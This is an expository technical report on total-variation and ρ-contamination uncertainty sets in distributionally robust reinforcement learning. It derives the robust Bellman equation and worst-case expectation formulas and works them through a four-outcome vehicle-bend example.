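# Total-variation and ρ-contamination uncertainty sets in distributionally robust reinforcement learning

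## Background: planning for the worst environment in a set

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning trains a decision rule for the worst environment in a set of possible environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains for a single environment, which is assumed to be correct. The set surrounds the designer's existing model, such as a simulator or an estimate from data, and its shape determines which errors in that model the decision rule can withstand. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh et al., 2026) describes two common shapes, each with a size ρ between 0 and 1. The total-variation (TV) set contains every distribution that gives each event a probability within ρ of the model's. The ρ-contamination set contains every mixture that puts weight 1−ρ on the model's distribution and weight ρ on any distribution.

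### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state s, an agent chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). For a delivery vehicle, the state might be its position and speed, the action a choice of steering and throttle, and the reward a positive number for each parcel it drops off. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the vehicle reached that state.

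A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value at state s is the expected total reward when the agent starts in s and follows π, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones and keeps the sum finite. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) call this upper bound the effective horizon in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

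The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

A state's value is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the only V that satisfies the equation.

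### Environment shift

All of this assumes that the agent's designer knows P. Usually the designer has only a nominal model P0, the transition probabilities of a simulator or the frequencies in a finite dataset. An environment shift is any difference between P0 and the transition probabilities at deployment. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warned in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal policies can be very sensitive to such differences.

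*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens. From a start state, each of two actions leads either to a good state with reward 1 or to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The first action reaches the good state with probability p, the second with probability 1−p. A policy that reaches the good state with probability q on every round has value γq/(1−γ²) at the start. With γ = 0.9 and a nominal p of 0.4, the second action is optimal, with q = 0.6 and a value of 2.84. If p is really 0.6, a modest shift, the same policy reaches the good state less often on every round and its value is 1.89, a third lower. The first action would have given 2.84.

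In larger problems the dependence is harder to see, because the value of a policy involves products of transition probabilities over many steps. Grand-Clément points out that a policy that does well under the estimated model need not do well even under models close to it. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, also describe a statistical problem called the optimizer's curse. Planning selects the action with the highest estimated value, and an action is more likely to be selected if its estimate is too high. The selected action's true value is therefore lower on average than its estimate, even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

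### The uncertainty set and the max-min objective

The robust answer is to stop trusting P0 alone. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U of transition models (some authors say "ambiguity set") and looks for the policy whose worst case over that set is best:

max_π min_{P∈U} V^{π,P}(s)

Here V^{π,P}(s) is the value of policy π at state s when the transition probabilities are P. The inner minimum is the robust value of π. If U contains only P0, this is the ordinary planning problem for P0. Enlarging U can only lower a policy's robust value or leave it unchanged, because the minimum is taken over more models.

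An uncertainty set can account for estimation error or for a real change in the environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) addresses estimation error with a confidence region that contains the true parameters with probability 1−β, chosen by the designer in advance. This region shrinks as data accumulate. If the deployed environment may differ from the training environment, however, the set is still needed no matter how much nominal data is collected. Most work on TV and ρ-contamination sets in reinforcement learning addresses this second problem, and it usually treats the rewards as known and only the transitions as uncertain.

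Ou and Bi trace the idea of planning for the worst environment in a set to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Much of the early work described the unknown probabilities by systems of linear inequalities. Ou and Bi reserve the name "distributionally robust" for a slightly different problem, in which the transition probabilities are random and their distribution is unknown. This report follows Chi and colleagues, and much of the reinforcement-learning literature, in using the name for a set of next-state distributions around P0.

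### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Planning with a minimum over whole models is, in general, much harder than ordinary planning. Grand-Clément proves that even computing the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on all instances. The best policy may also need to depend on past states and actions.

Rectangularity, or (s,a)-rectangularity in full, makes the problem tractable. The set U is rectangular if it consists of all the models formed by choosing one next-state distribution from a set U(s,a) for each state and action. The worst distribution for one state and action then doesn't restrict the worst distribution for another. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, separates the states but lets the actions within a state share constraints. In the three-state example, rectangularity allows both actions to have a 0.4 chance of reaching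 the good state, although the two chances add up to 1 in every model with a single p. The assumption can therefore admit models that no real shift would produce.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed how the recursion follows. Suppose that a finite number of steps remains. The expected total reward is r(s,a) plus γ times the average, over the next state s′, of the expected total from s′ onwards. Since the choice of the first distribution p leaves every later choice open, the minimum over whole models splits into two nested minima. The inner one finds the lowest continuation value from each s′. The outer one finds the p in U(s,a) with the lowest average of those continuation values. If the agent picks the best action at each step, and the number of steps goes to infinity, the result is the robust Bellman equation:

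V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ min_{p∈U(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) V(s′) }

The only change from the ordinary equation is that a worst-case expectation, the minimum over p, has taken the place of the nominal average.

The new equation also has exactly one solution, by nearly the same argument as before. Let V and W be two guesses that differ by at most d at every state. The average of V exceeds the average of W by at most d under the distribution in U(s,a) that is worst for W. The worst-case expectation of V is no higher than that average of V, so it exceeds the worst-case expectation of W by at most d. The same holds with V and W exchanged. Discounting reduces the bound to γd, and taking the maximum over actions does not increase it. Value iteration therefore still converges to a unique fixed point, and each pass multiplies the error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 passes cut any initial error at least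 a hundredfold. Iyengar proved that this fixed point is the optimal robust value. With finitely many states and actions, choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomization.

This assumption can be loosened only slightly if the same recursion is to hold. Grand-Clément shows that the recursion gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included.

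### The game against nature

Iyengar interprets the max-min objective as a contest in which the decision maker announces a policy and an adversary, having observed it, picks the model in the set that minimizes the reward. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, set up the same contest between a controller and "nature", but with costs instead of rewards, so the controller minimizes and nature maximizes. The adversary is a way of describing the worst case and doesn't imply that the environment is actually hostile. It is useful because it raises questions that are hard to see in the formula.

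A robust model must specify whether nature fixes the transition probabilities once or may change them at every step. Fixing them is the natural assumption for estimation error, where there is one true P. But the robust Bellman recursion follows most directly from letting nature choose again on every visit to a state. Iyengar showed that both assumptions give the same value for a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step, because nature's best reply to such a policy is itself a fixed model.

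Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that the value is the same whether the controller moves first, nature moves first, or they alternate. Grand-Clément explains intuitively that under rectangularity, nature can find the worst distribution for each action separately, so its choice does not depend on which action the policy takes.

Grand-Clément's results imply that under rectangularity, some stationary policy does as well in the worst case as any policy with memory, even when nature must keep to one model. Iyengar's remark that stationary policies are not optimal in that setting, because a policy that learns could do better, therefore cannot be right for the worst-case value. In the three-state example, nature can fix both actions at a 0.4 chance of the good state, so learning about them does not help. A learning policy may still earn more in the milder models of the set, but the max-min objective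 counts only the worst case.

### The lower-bound guarantee

The robust value comes with a guarantee that follows in one line from its definition. A minimum over a set is no larger than any member's value, so for every policy π and every deployed model P* in U:

V^{π,P*}(s) ≥ min_{P∈U} V^{π,P}(s)

If the deployed model lies in the set, the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's value in that model. Qu and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for teams of agents, also assuming that the test environment belongs to the set. There is no guarantee outside the set. In the three-state example, if each action's chance of the good state can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the robust value is 1.89. If the chosen action's chance is 0.3 in the deployed environment, that environment lies outside the set and the policy earns 1.42, which is below the robust value.

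The bound concerns an expected value, so a single run can still go badly. It also does not compare policies, so the nominal policy may earn more reward than the robust one in a particular deployed model, even one inside the set. A stationary policy has the same worst case against a fixed opponent as against a changing one, so the guarantee extends to an environment that drifts over time, provided that it stays in the set at every step. Because of rectangularity, only the states and actions the policy meets at deployment need to satisfy the condition, since errors elsewhere in the model do not affect the policy's value.

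When the designer builds the set from data, it contains the true model only with some probability. The guarantee then holds with at least that probability; proving this is an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes. When the environment itself changes, there is usually no such probability, and the guarantee depends on whether the set has the right shape and size for the change that occurs.

### A four-outcome example

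For every state and action, the robust Bellman equation uses the uncertainty set only to find the worst-case expected value of the next state. We can therefore compare sets using a single instance of this problem. Suppose the delivery vehicle takes a bend at a certain speed, and this action has four possible next states with known values.

| Next state | Value | Nominal probability |
|---|---|---|
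| Crash | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 4 | 0.2 |
| Normal | 6 | 0.7 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.1 |

The nominal mean is 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.0. The crash is a fail state, meaning that the vehicle stays there and collects no further reward. Its value is therefore zero, the lowest possible when rewards are nonnegative. The nominal probability of a crash is also zero, as it would be in a simulator that does not model crashes.

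The worst-case expectation is the smallest possible value of 4·p(slow) + 6·p(normal) + 10·p(fast) over the distributions p in the uncertainty set. It is 6.0 if the set contains only the nominal distribution, and 0 if the set contains every distribution on the four states, because one of them puts all its weight on the crash. A set of intermediate size gives a value between 0 and 6.0 that depends on which outcomes may lose probability and whether the crash may gain any.

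## The ρ-contamination set

One set of intermediate size comes from supposing that the nominal model picks the next state most of the time and that an unknown process picks it otherwise. For a state s and action a, the ρ-contamination set contains every distribution of the form

Q = (1−ρ) P0(·|s,a) + ρν

where ν is any distribution over the states. Drawing a next state from Q amounts to tossing a biased coin: with probability 1−ρ the next state comes from P0, and with probability ρ it comes from ν. At ρ = 0 the set contains only P0, and at ρ = 1 it contains every distribution. Because of rectangularity, ν can differ from one state and action to another.

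### Origin and names

The statistician Peter Huber used this kind of mixture in the 1960s to model bad data. He supposed that most measurements follow a familiar distribution, such as the normal curve, and that a fraction ε are gross errors with an unknown distribution. The ordinary average is then a poor estimate, because a few errors can change it a lot.

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, studied the related problem of deciding which of two distributions produced a set of observations. The classical test computes the ratio of each observation's probabilities under the two distributions and multiplies the ratios, so a single ratio near zero can outweigh all the others. Huber limited each ratio to a fixed range and proved that the resulting test has the best worst-case performance when the true distribution lies in a suitable neighborhood of one of the two.

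Wang and Zou (2021) brought the set into reinforcement learning in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. They wanted to learn a robust policy from a single run of an inaccurate simulator with unknown transition probabilities, and the set's worst case is easy to estimate from such samples. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the set for robust Q-learning, on the grounds that designers rarely know the exact form of the uncertainty and need a set they can compute with.

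In Huber's problems, the contaminated observations are errors in the data, and the statistician tries to limit their influence. In robust reinforcement learning, the training samples come from P0 and the contaminated transitions happen at deployment, so the vehicle actually enters the states drawn from ν. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning from corrupted data as a fundamentally different problem from theirs.

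Wang and Zou write R for the radius, so many papers call this the R-contamination set. Statisticians usually call it ε-contamination or Huber contamination. In the theory of imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty by sets of distributions, it is called the linear-vacuous model. In *Special Cases*, Destercke and Dubois (2014) describe it as a mixture of a linear part, the ordinary expectation under P0, and a vacuous part, which carries no information.

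### The probability floor

An equivalent definition does not mention ν. A distribution Q belongs to the set exactly when

Q(A) ≥ (1−ρ) P0(A) for every event A

where an event is any collection of next states. Every nominal outcome therefore keeps at least a 1−ρ share of its probability. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, prove the equivalence in both directions.

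Suppose first that Q = (1−ρ)P0 + ρν. Then Q(A) = (1−ρ)P0(A) + ρν(A). Since ν(A) cannot be negative, Q(A) is at least (1−ρ)P0(A).

For the converse, suppose that ρ > 0 and that Q satisfies the inequality for every event. Let S(A) = Q(A) − (1−ρ)P0(A) be the amount by which Q(A) exceeds its lower bound. S is never negative, and it adds up over non-overlapping events because Q and P0 do. Its total over all states is 1 − (1−ρ) = ρ, so ν = S/ρ is a probability distribution and Q = (1−ρ)P0 + ρν. If ρ = 0, applying the inequality to A and to its complement shows that Q = P0.

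With finitely many states, we only need to check each state separately, because the inequalities for single states add up to the inequality for any event. For the delivery vehicle's bend at ρ = 0.1, the lower bounds are 0.18 for slow, 0.63 for normal and 0.09 for fast. They sum to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 can go to any outcome, including the crash. Applying the lower bound to the complement of A gives an upper bound on Q(A) of (1−ρ)P0(A) + ρ. The probability of a crash can therefore rise from 0 to at most 0.1.

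A shift belongs to the set exactly when every probability is at or above its floor. Suppose a wet road changes the probabilities to 0.27 for slow, 0.64 for normal and 0.09 for fast. All three meet their floors, so the set at ρ = 0.1 contains this shift, with ν putting 0.9 on slow and 0.1 on normal. The coin toss is only a way to picture the mixture, so the set can contain a mild change that affects every trip as well as a breakdown on one trip in ten.

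Chen and colleagues also use the floor to measure how far Q is from P0, by taking the smallest ρ for which the set contains Q. This ρ equals the largest fraction of nominal probability that any event loses under Q, so it can be large even when little probability moves. For example, if a speed limiter turns every fast outcome into a normal one, fast outcomes lose all their probability, and the set contains the new distribution only at ρ = 1. The TV set already contains it at ρ = 0.1 because that set limits absolute changes in probability.

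### The worst-case expectation

For any member Q of the set, the expected next-state value splits into two terms:

E_Q[V] = (1−ρ) E_P0[V] + ρ E_ν[V]

The adversary chooses only ν, so the first term is fixed. An average cannot be lower than the smallest of the numbers that go into it, so E_ν[V] is at least min V, the lowest value of any state. It equals min V when ν puts all its probability on a state with that value. The worst-case expectation is therefore

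min_Q E_Q[V] = (1−ρ) E_P0[V] + ρ min V

Wang and Zou's 2022 paper gives the same formula for costs, with a maximum in place of the minimum.

The adversary therefore puts all of ρ on the state with the lowest value, or divides it in any way among states that tie for the lowest. It cannot choose where this probability comes from, because every nominal probability is multiplied by the same factor, 1−ρ. The worst-case expected value is lower than the nominal mean by ρ(E_P0[V] − min V), which depends on the nominal distribution only through its mean.

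Putting the formula into the robust Bellman equation gives

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ(1−ρ) Σ_{s′} P0(s′|s,a) V(s′) } + γρ min V

The last term can be moved outside the maximum because it is the same for every action. It is also the same for every state, so the robust problem has the same solution as an ordinary one with a smaller discount factor. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, point to this equivalence when they call the set very limited compared with more general ones.

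If there is a fail state and rewards are nonnegative, min V is zero and the last term disappears. Qu and colleagues use this shorter form for teams of agents. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) also assumes a fail state, but for policies that must satisfy constraints as well as earn reward.

The formula can break down when values have no lower limit, because the adversary can pick ever worse states. Chen and colleagues show, for losses, that the worst case is then infinitely bad for any ρ above zero. To avoid this, they learn from data a bounded region that holds most of the probability, confine ν to that region, and bound the contribution of the rest separately. Discounted problems with bounded rewards do not have this difficulty, because their values are bounded.

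### The four-outcome example at ρ = 0.1

With finitely many states, the set has one corner for each state, which is the distribution that assigns all of the contamination mass ρ to that state. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the set as all mixtures of these corners. Mixing corners only averages their expected values, so the lowest expected value in the set always occurs at a corner.

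| State that receives the extra 0.1 | Crash | Slow | Normal | Fast | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| Normal | 0 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| Fast | 0 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 6.4 |

The worst case is the crash corner, and the formula gives the same number, 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. The simulator assigns a crash zero probability, yet the whole drop from 6.0 comes from the crash, because its value is the min V in the formula.

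Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that the set allows impossible jumps between states. A gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position, but not to an arbitrary point in the state space within one step. They also give the example of a grid world in which an agent walks beside a cliff. Planning for an accidental fall makes sense when the agent is next to the edge, but the formula still includes the value of falling with weight ρ when the agent is several moves away and cannot fall in a single step.

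Their alternative, the adjacent R-contamination set, restricts ν to states that the nominal model can reach from s in one step. At the bend, ν can then put probability only on slow, normal and fast. The lowest value among these states is 4, so the worst case is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, which is 0.2 below the nominal mean instead of 0.6.

This calculation depends on the vehicle's other actions, because Hwang and Hong count a state as a neighbor if any action in s can lead to it. If the vehicle could crash in the simulator by taking the same bend faster, the crash would be a neighbor for the slower action too, and the worst case would again be 5.4.

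Hwang and Hong argue that a transition that is infeasible in the nominal model will probably remain infeasible at deployment. This is plausible for the drone, because the laws of motion rule out distant jumps in both simulation and real flight. It is much less plausible for the bend, where a crash has zero probability only because the simulator leaves crashes out. The restricted set also excludes the crash, so a policy trained with it has no protection against one.

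### What the set assumes about an unknown shift

A designer who uses the ρ-contamination set assumes that the nominal model is right at least 1−ρ of the time and assumes nothing about the rest. Destercke and Dubois interpret 1−ρ as the probability that a source of information is reliable. Their example is a watch with a known probability of being broken, in which case the time could be anything. If that probability is 0.1 and the watch reads three o'clock, the probability that it is three o'clock is at least 0.9, and the other 0.1 cannot be assigned to any particular time.

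The set allows ν to be any distribution over the four outcomes at the bend, which reflects knowing nothing about what happens when the model fails. Treating the outcomes as equally likely would be a specific assumption about that case. It would give ν a mean of 5 and an overall expectation of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9, whereas the least favorable ν gives the worst-case expectation of 5.4.

Wang and Zou (2022) recommend the set for systems that face random perturbations, adversarial attacks or outliers in sampling. A burst tire, for example, interrupts otherwise normal driving, and the designer may have little idea where the vehicle will end up. If the designer knows something about the disturbance, such as how far a gust can push a drone, the basic set cannot represent that knowledge.

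The assumption about the nominal model is also stricter than "right most of the time" may suggest, because it must hold at every state and action the policy meets. Suppose the simulator is perfect at 99 of the 100 bends on a route, but the last bend is icy and half of the probability of each nominal outcome there goes to a crash. Averaged over the route, the simulator is right 99.5% of the time, but a set with the same ρ at every bend contains this environment only if ρ is at least 0.5.

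## The total-variation set

For each state and action, the total-variation (TV) set contains every next-state distribution Q whose total-variation distance from P0(·|s,a) is at most ρ. This limits the total probability that can move, regardless of which outcomes it comes from, whereas the ρ-contamination set limits the fraction of nominal probability that each outcome can lose. Under the TV set, an outcome can therefore lose all its probability if its nominal probability is at most ρ.

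### Total-variation distance

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(Q, P0) = ½ Σ_{s′} |Q(s′) − P0(s′|s,a)|

Suppose again that a wet road changes the probabilities at the bend from 0.2 to 0.27 for slow, from 0.7 to 0.64 for normal and from 0.1 to 0.09 for fast. The absolute differences are 0.07, 0.06 and 0.01, so the distance is half their sum, 0.07. The factor of one half corrects for counting moved probability twice, once at the state it leaves and once at the state it reaches.

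The distance also equals the largest change in the probability of any event A:

TV(Q, P0) = max_A |Q(A) − P0(A)|

To see why the two formulas agree, let G be the set of states whose probability rises. Both distributions sum to 1, so the probability of G rises by as much as the probability of the other states falls, and each change is half the sum of the absolute differences. No event's probability can change by more, because it can rise by at most the total rise and fall by at most the total fall. On the wet road, G contains only the slow outcome, and its probability rises by 0.07.

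The total-variation distance lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 the set contains only P0, and at ρ = 1 it contains every distribution. Checking each state separately is enough to tell whether a distribution belongs to the ρ-contamination set, but not whether it belongs to the total-variation set. If ten states gain 0.02 each and ten others lose 0.02 each, no state's probability changes by more than 0.02, but the probability of reaching one of the first ten rises by 0.2.

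### L1 radii are twice as large

*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) includes the factor of one half in its definition. Other authors leave it out and use the L1 norm, the sum of absolute differences. The L1 distance between two distributions can be as large as 2, and an L1 radius of 0.2 gives the same set as a TV radius of 0.1.

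The difference between L1 and TV radii matters when comparing results or reusing a radius from another paper. For example, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) report experiments with an L1 radius of 0.05 in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*. The adversary can move at most 0.025 of the probability, so the matching TV radius is 0.025. Using 0.05 as the TV radius would let the adversary move twice as much.

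In *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann call the L1 radius a budget. They also let the designer weight each state, so that changing the probability of some states uses more of the budget. Their set is a TV set only when all the weights are equal. With weights of 1, its TV radius is half the budget.

### Drawing the nominal and shifted states together

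A coupling is a way of drawing two random outcomes jointly so that each keeps its own distribution. A distribution Q belongs to the TV set exactly when some coupling makes a next state drawn from Q agree with the nominal next state with probability at least 1−ρ.

Let α be the distance between P0 and Q, and suppose it is above 0 and below 1. At each state, the smaller of the two probabilities is the part that P0 and Q share. On the wet road the shared parts are 0.2 for slow, 0.64 for normal and 0.09 for fast. They sum to 0.93, which is 1−α. The joint draw works as follows:

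- With probability 1−α, draw one state in proportion to the shared parts and use it as both next states.
- With probability α, draw the nominal next state from the states that lose probability, in proportion to their losses, and draw the shifted next state from the states that gain, in proportion to their gains.

The nominal next state then has distribution P0, because each nominal probability is the shared part plus any loss. Similarly, the shifted next state has distribution Q, because each shifted probability is the shared part plus any gain. On the wet road, the two next states differ on 7% of trips, where the vehicle leaves the bend slowly instead of at normal or fast speed.

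Conversely, suppose the two next states differ with probability at most ρ. Whenever the shifted state is in an event A and the nominal state is not, the two states differ, so Q(A) can exceed P0(A) by at most ρ. The same argument with the two states exchanged shows that P0(A) can exceed Q(A) by at most ρ, so Q is in the TV set.

Coupling also lets us compare the two uncertainty sets directly. In the ρ-contamination set, the coin toss is independent of what would have happened without the disturbance, whereas in the TV set the disturbance can depend on it. The speed limiter acts only on the one trip in ten when the vehicle would otherwise have been fast, so the TV set already contains it at ρ = 0.1.

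### The worst-case expectation

Moving at most ρ of probability between states turns P0 into any distribution in the TV set. Moving an amount m from a state with value v to a state with value u changes the expected value by m(u − v). To lower the expected value as much as possible, the adversary moves probability to the state with the lowest value. It takes from the state with the highest value first, then from the next highest, until it has moved ρ. At most one state loses only part of its probability.

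After the adversary has taken ρ from the best outcomes, the worst 1−ρ share of the nominal outcomes remains. Let L be the average value over this share, called the lower-tail mean. The worst-case expectation is

min_Q E_Q[V] = ρ min V + (1−ρ) L

If ρ is large enough for the adversary to move all probability away from states with values above the minimum, then L and the whole expression both equal min V.

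Chen and colleagues give this formula for losses, with the signs reversed, and prove it using the coupling. They describe the adversary as deleting a share ρ of the nominal probability while adding the same amount at the worst state. In the ρ-contamination set, the adversary can add probability at the worst state but cannot choose which outcomes lose it, so the formula has the nominal mean in place of L. The lower-tail mean is never above the nominal mean, so at the same ρ the TV worst-case value is never higher than the ρ-contamination one.

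The lower-tail mean L is also called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). In finance, CVaR often means the average over the worst 5% or 10% of outcomes, but here, at ρ = 0.1, L averages over the worst 90%. Because L leaves out only the best tenth of outcomes, most of the pessimism in the formula can come from min V.

Ho and colleagues call a state that loses probability a donor and one that gains it a receiver. In their example, four states have values 4, 3, 2 and 1 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The state with value 1 is always the receiver. As the radius grows, the donor is first the state with value 4, then the state with value 3 and finally the state with value 2. The mean falls from its nominal 2.6 to 2.0 once the adversary has moved 0.2 of the probability, to 1.4 once it has moved 0.5 and to 1.0 once it has moved 0.9. The mean falls more slowly each time the donor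 changes, because the adversary takes probability from the most valuable states first.

Finding the worst case this way requires little more than sorting the states by value. Ho and colleagues show that with equal weights the time grows roughly as S log S for S states, whereas the worst-case time of general linear-programming solvers grows roughly as S⁴. Sorting also avoids searching the corners of the set. The ρ-contamination set has only one corner per state, but Asadi and colleagues point out that an L1 set can have exponentially many.

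### The four-outcome example at ρ = 0.1

At the bend, the best outcome is fast, with value 10 and nominal probability 0.1. The adversary can move all of this probability to the crash.

| Next state | Value | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Slow | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Normal | 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

The expected value falls from 6.0 to 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.0. The formula gives the same result. The worst 90% of the nominal outcomes are the slow and normal ones, so L = (0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 6)/0.9, or about 5.56, and the worst-case value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5.56 = 5.0.

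*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) derives a shortcut for small radii, which subtracts a penalty from the nominal mean. The penalty is the L1 radius times half the difference between the highest and lowest values. At the bend, the L1 radius is 0.2 and half the difference is 5, so the penalty is 1.0 and the result is again 5.0.

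The shortcut works here because the best outcome has probability at least ρ. It fails at ρ = 0.2, where the adversary can move only 0.1 from fast to crash and must take the other 0.1 from normal. The first move lowers the expectation by 1.0 and the second by only 0.6, so the worst-case expectation is 4.4, but the shortcut gives 4.0. The formula with the lower-tail mean is correct at every radius.

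### The dual formula

The worst case can also be found by searching over a single number η instead of over distributions. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove that

min_Q E_Q[V] = max_η { η − E_P0[(η − V)₊] − ρ(η − min V)₊ }

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If all values lie between 0 and some maximum H, it is enough to search for η in that range.

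The first two terms together are the nominal mean after every value above η is lowered to η. The last term is the most that moving a probability mass of ρ can reduce this capped mean, because the capped values range from min V to η.

No choice of η puts the expression in braces above the worst-case mean, because the expression is a lower bound on E_Q[V] for every Q in the set. The mean of V under Q is at least the mean of the capped values under Q. That capped mean is at most ρ(η − min V)₊ below the capped mean under P0.

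The bound is exact at the best η, which is the highest value in the worst 1−ρ share of outcomes, where the adversary stops taking probability. The capped nominal mean is then (1−ρ)L + ρη, because the best ρ share of outcomes is capped at η. Subtracting ρ(η − min V) leaves (1−ρ)L + ρ min V, the result of the mass-moving argument. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) solves many worst-case problems this way, by constructing a candidate worst distribution and a candidate bound and showing that their values match.

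At the bend with ρ = 0.1, min V is 0 and the expression takes these values:

| η | Capped nominal mean | ρ(η − min V) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The maximum is 5.0, as before, and every η from 6 to 10 attains it. The fast outcome has a nominal probability of exactly 0.1, so raising the cap within this range increases the nominal mean and the subtracted term at the same rate. With finitely many states, the expression is made of straight segments that meet at the states' values, so some state's value is always an optimal η.

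The dual formula depends only on min V and an average under P0, so an algorithm can estimate the worst case from nominal samples without observing any shifted environment.

### Whether impossible states can gain probability

The worst case of 5.0 is possible only if the crash can have positive probability even though its nominal probability is zero. Authors disagree about whether a TV set should allow this, and the difference is easy to miss because they often write the same formula for the distance.

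One convention comes from treating TV distance as an f-divergence. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities, averaged under P0:

Σ_{s′} P0(s′) f(Q(s′)/P0(s′))

With f(t) = ½|t − 1|, the f-divergence is half the sum of the absolute differences between Q and P0. The ratio Q/P0 is undefined where P0 is zero, so papers that use this definition usually require Q to be zero there too, a condition called absolute continuity. The other convention applies the half-sum directly to any two distributions, so a state with zero probability under P0 can receive probability up to ρ.

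Under the f-divergence convention, the worst state available at the bend is slow, with value 4. The adversary moves 0.1 of probability from fast to slow, which makes the expected value 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4. Both formulas still hold if min V is taken only over states with positive nominal probability. For example, 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5.56 = 5.4.

The ρ-contamination set also gave 5.4 at this radius, but the match is a coincidence. Its worst case includes a 0.1 probability of a crash, whereas the f-divergence worst case has no crashes.

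Lu and colleagues report that earlier work on learning with TV sets, including that of Xu and colleagues, relied on the f-divergence convention. Yet Xu and colleagues define their set as all distributions within a distance ρ of the nominal one, measured as half the L1 distance, and state no restriction on states the nominal model cannot reach. Readers can tell which convention a method follows by checking whether its worst case takes the minimum value over all states or only over those the nominal model can reach.

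The two conventions agree when every state has positive nominal probability. Lu and colleagues use this to prove the dual formula for the direct definition. They mix P0 with a small share of the uniform distribution, so that every state has positive probability, and apply the known f-divergence result. They then let the uniform share shrink to zero and show that both sides of the formula converge to their values for P0.

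Under the f-divergence convention, the worst case can instead jump when a nominal probability reaches zero. If the simulator gave a crash a probability of one in a million, the adversary could raise it to just over 0.1, and the worst case would be about 5.0. If the simulator gave it a probability of exactly zero, the adversary couldn't raise it at all, and the worst case would be 5.4. This is awkward when the nominal probabilities come from a finite dataset, because a zero may only mean that nobody has seen the event yet.

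There is still a good reason to exclude some states. Kumar and colleagues argue, as Hwang and Hong do for the ρ-contamination set, that a shifted model should not give positive probability to impossible transitions. Both arguments face the same difficulty, because a zero probability in the nominal model may reflect a physical limit or only a gap in the simulator.

Asadi and colleagues use a definition that can separate these cases. Each state-action pair has a declared list of possible next states, and the adversary can move probability only within that list. A designer could list the crash at the bend, even though its nominal probability is zero, and leave it off the list on a straight, empty road. The worst case at the bend would then be 5.0, and the adversary could not introduce a crash on the straight road. The designer must know which failures are possible, but doesn't need to know their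 probabilities.

The choice of convention can matter far more over many steps than over one. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and has two states, one that pays a reward of 1 at every step and one that pays nothing. In the nominal model, neither state ever leads to the other. Under the f-divergence convention, the rewarding state is worth 100 at any radius, because the adversary cannot move the agent out of it. Under the direct definition with ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move the agent to the other state with probability 0.1 at every step. The expected total over the 100 steps is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or about 10.

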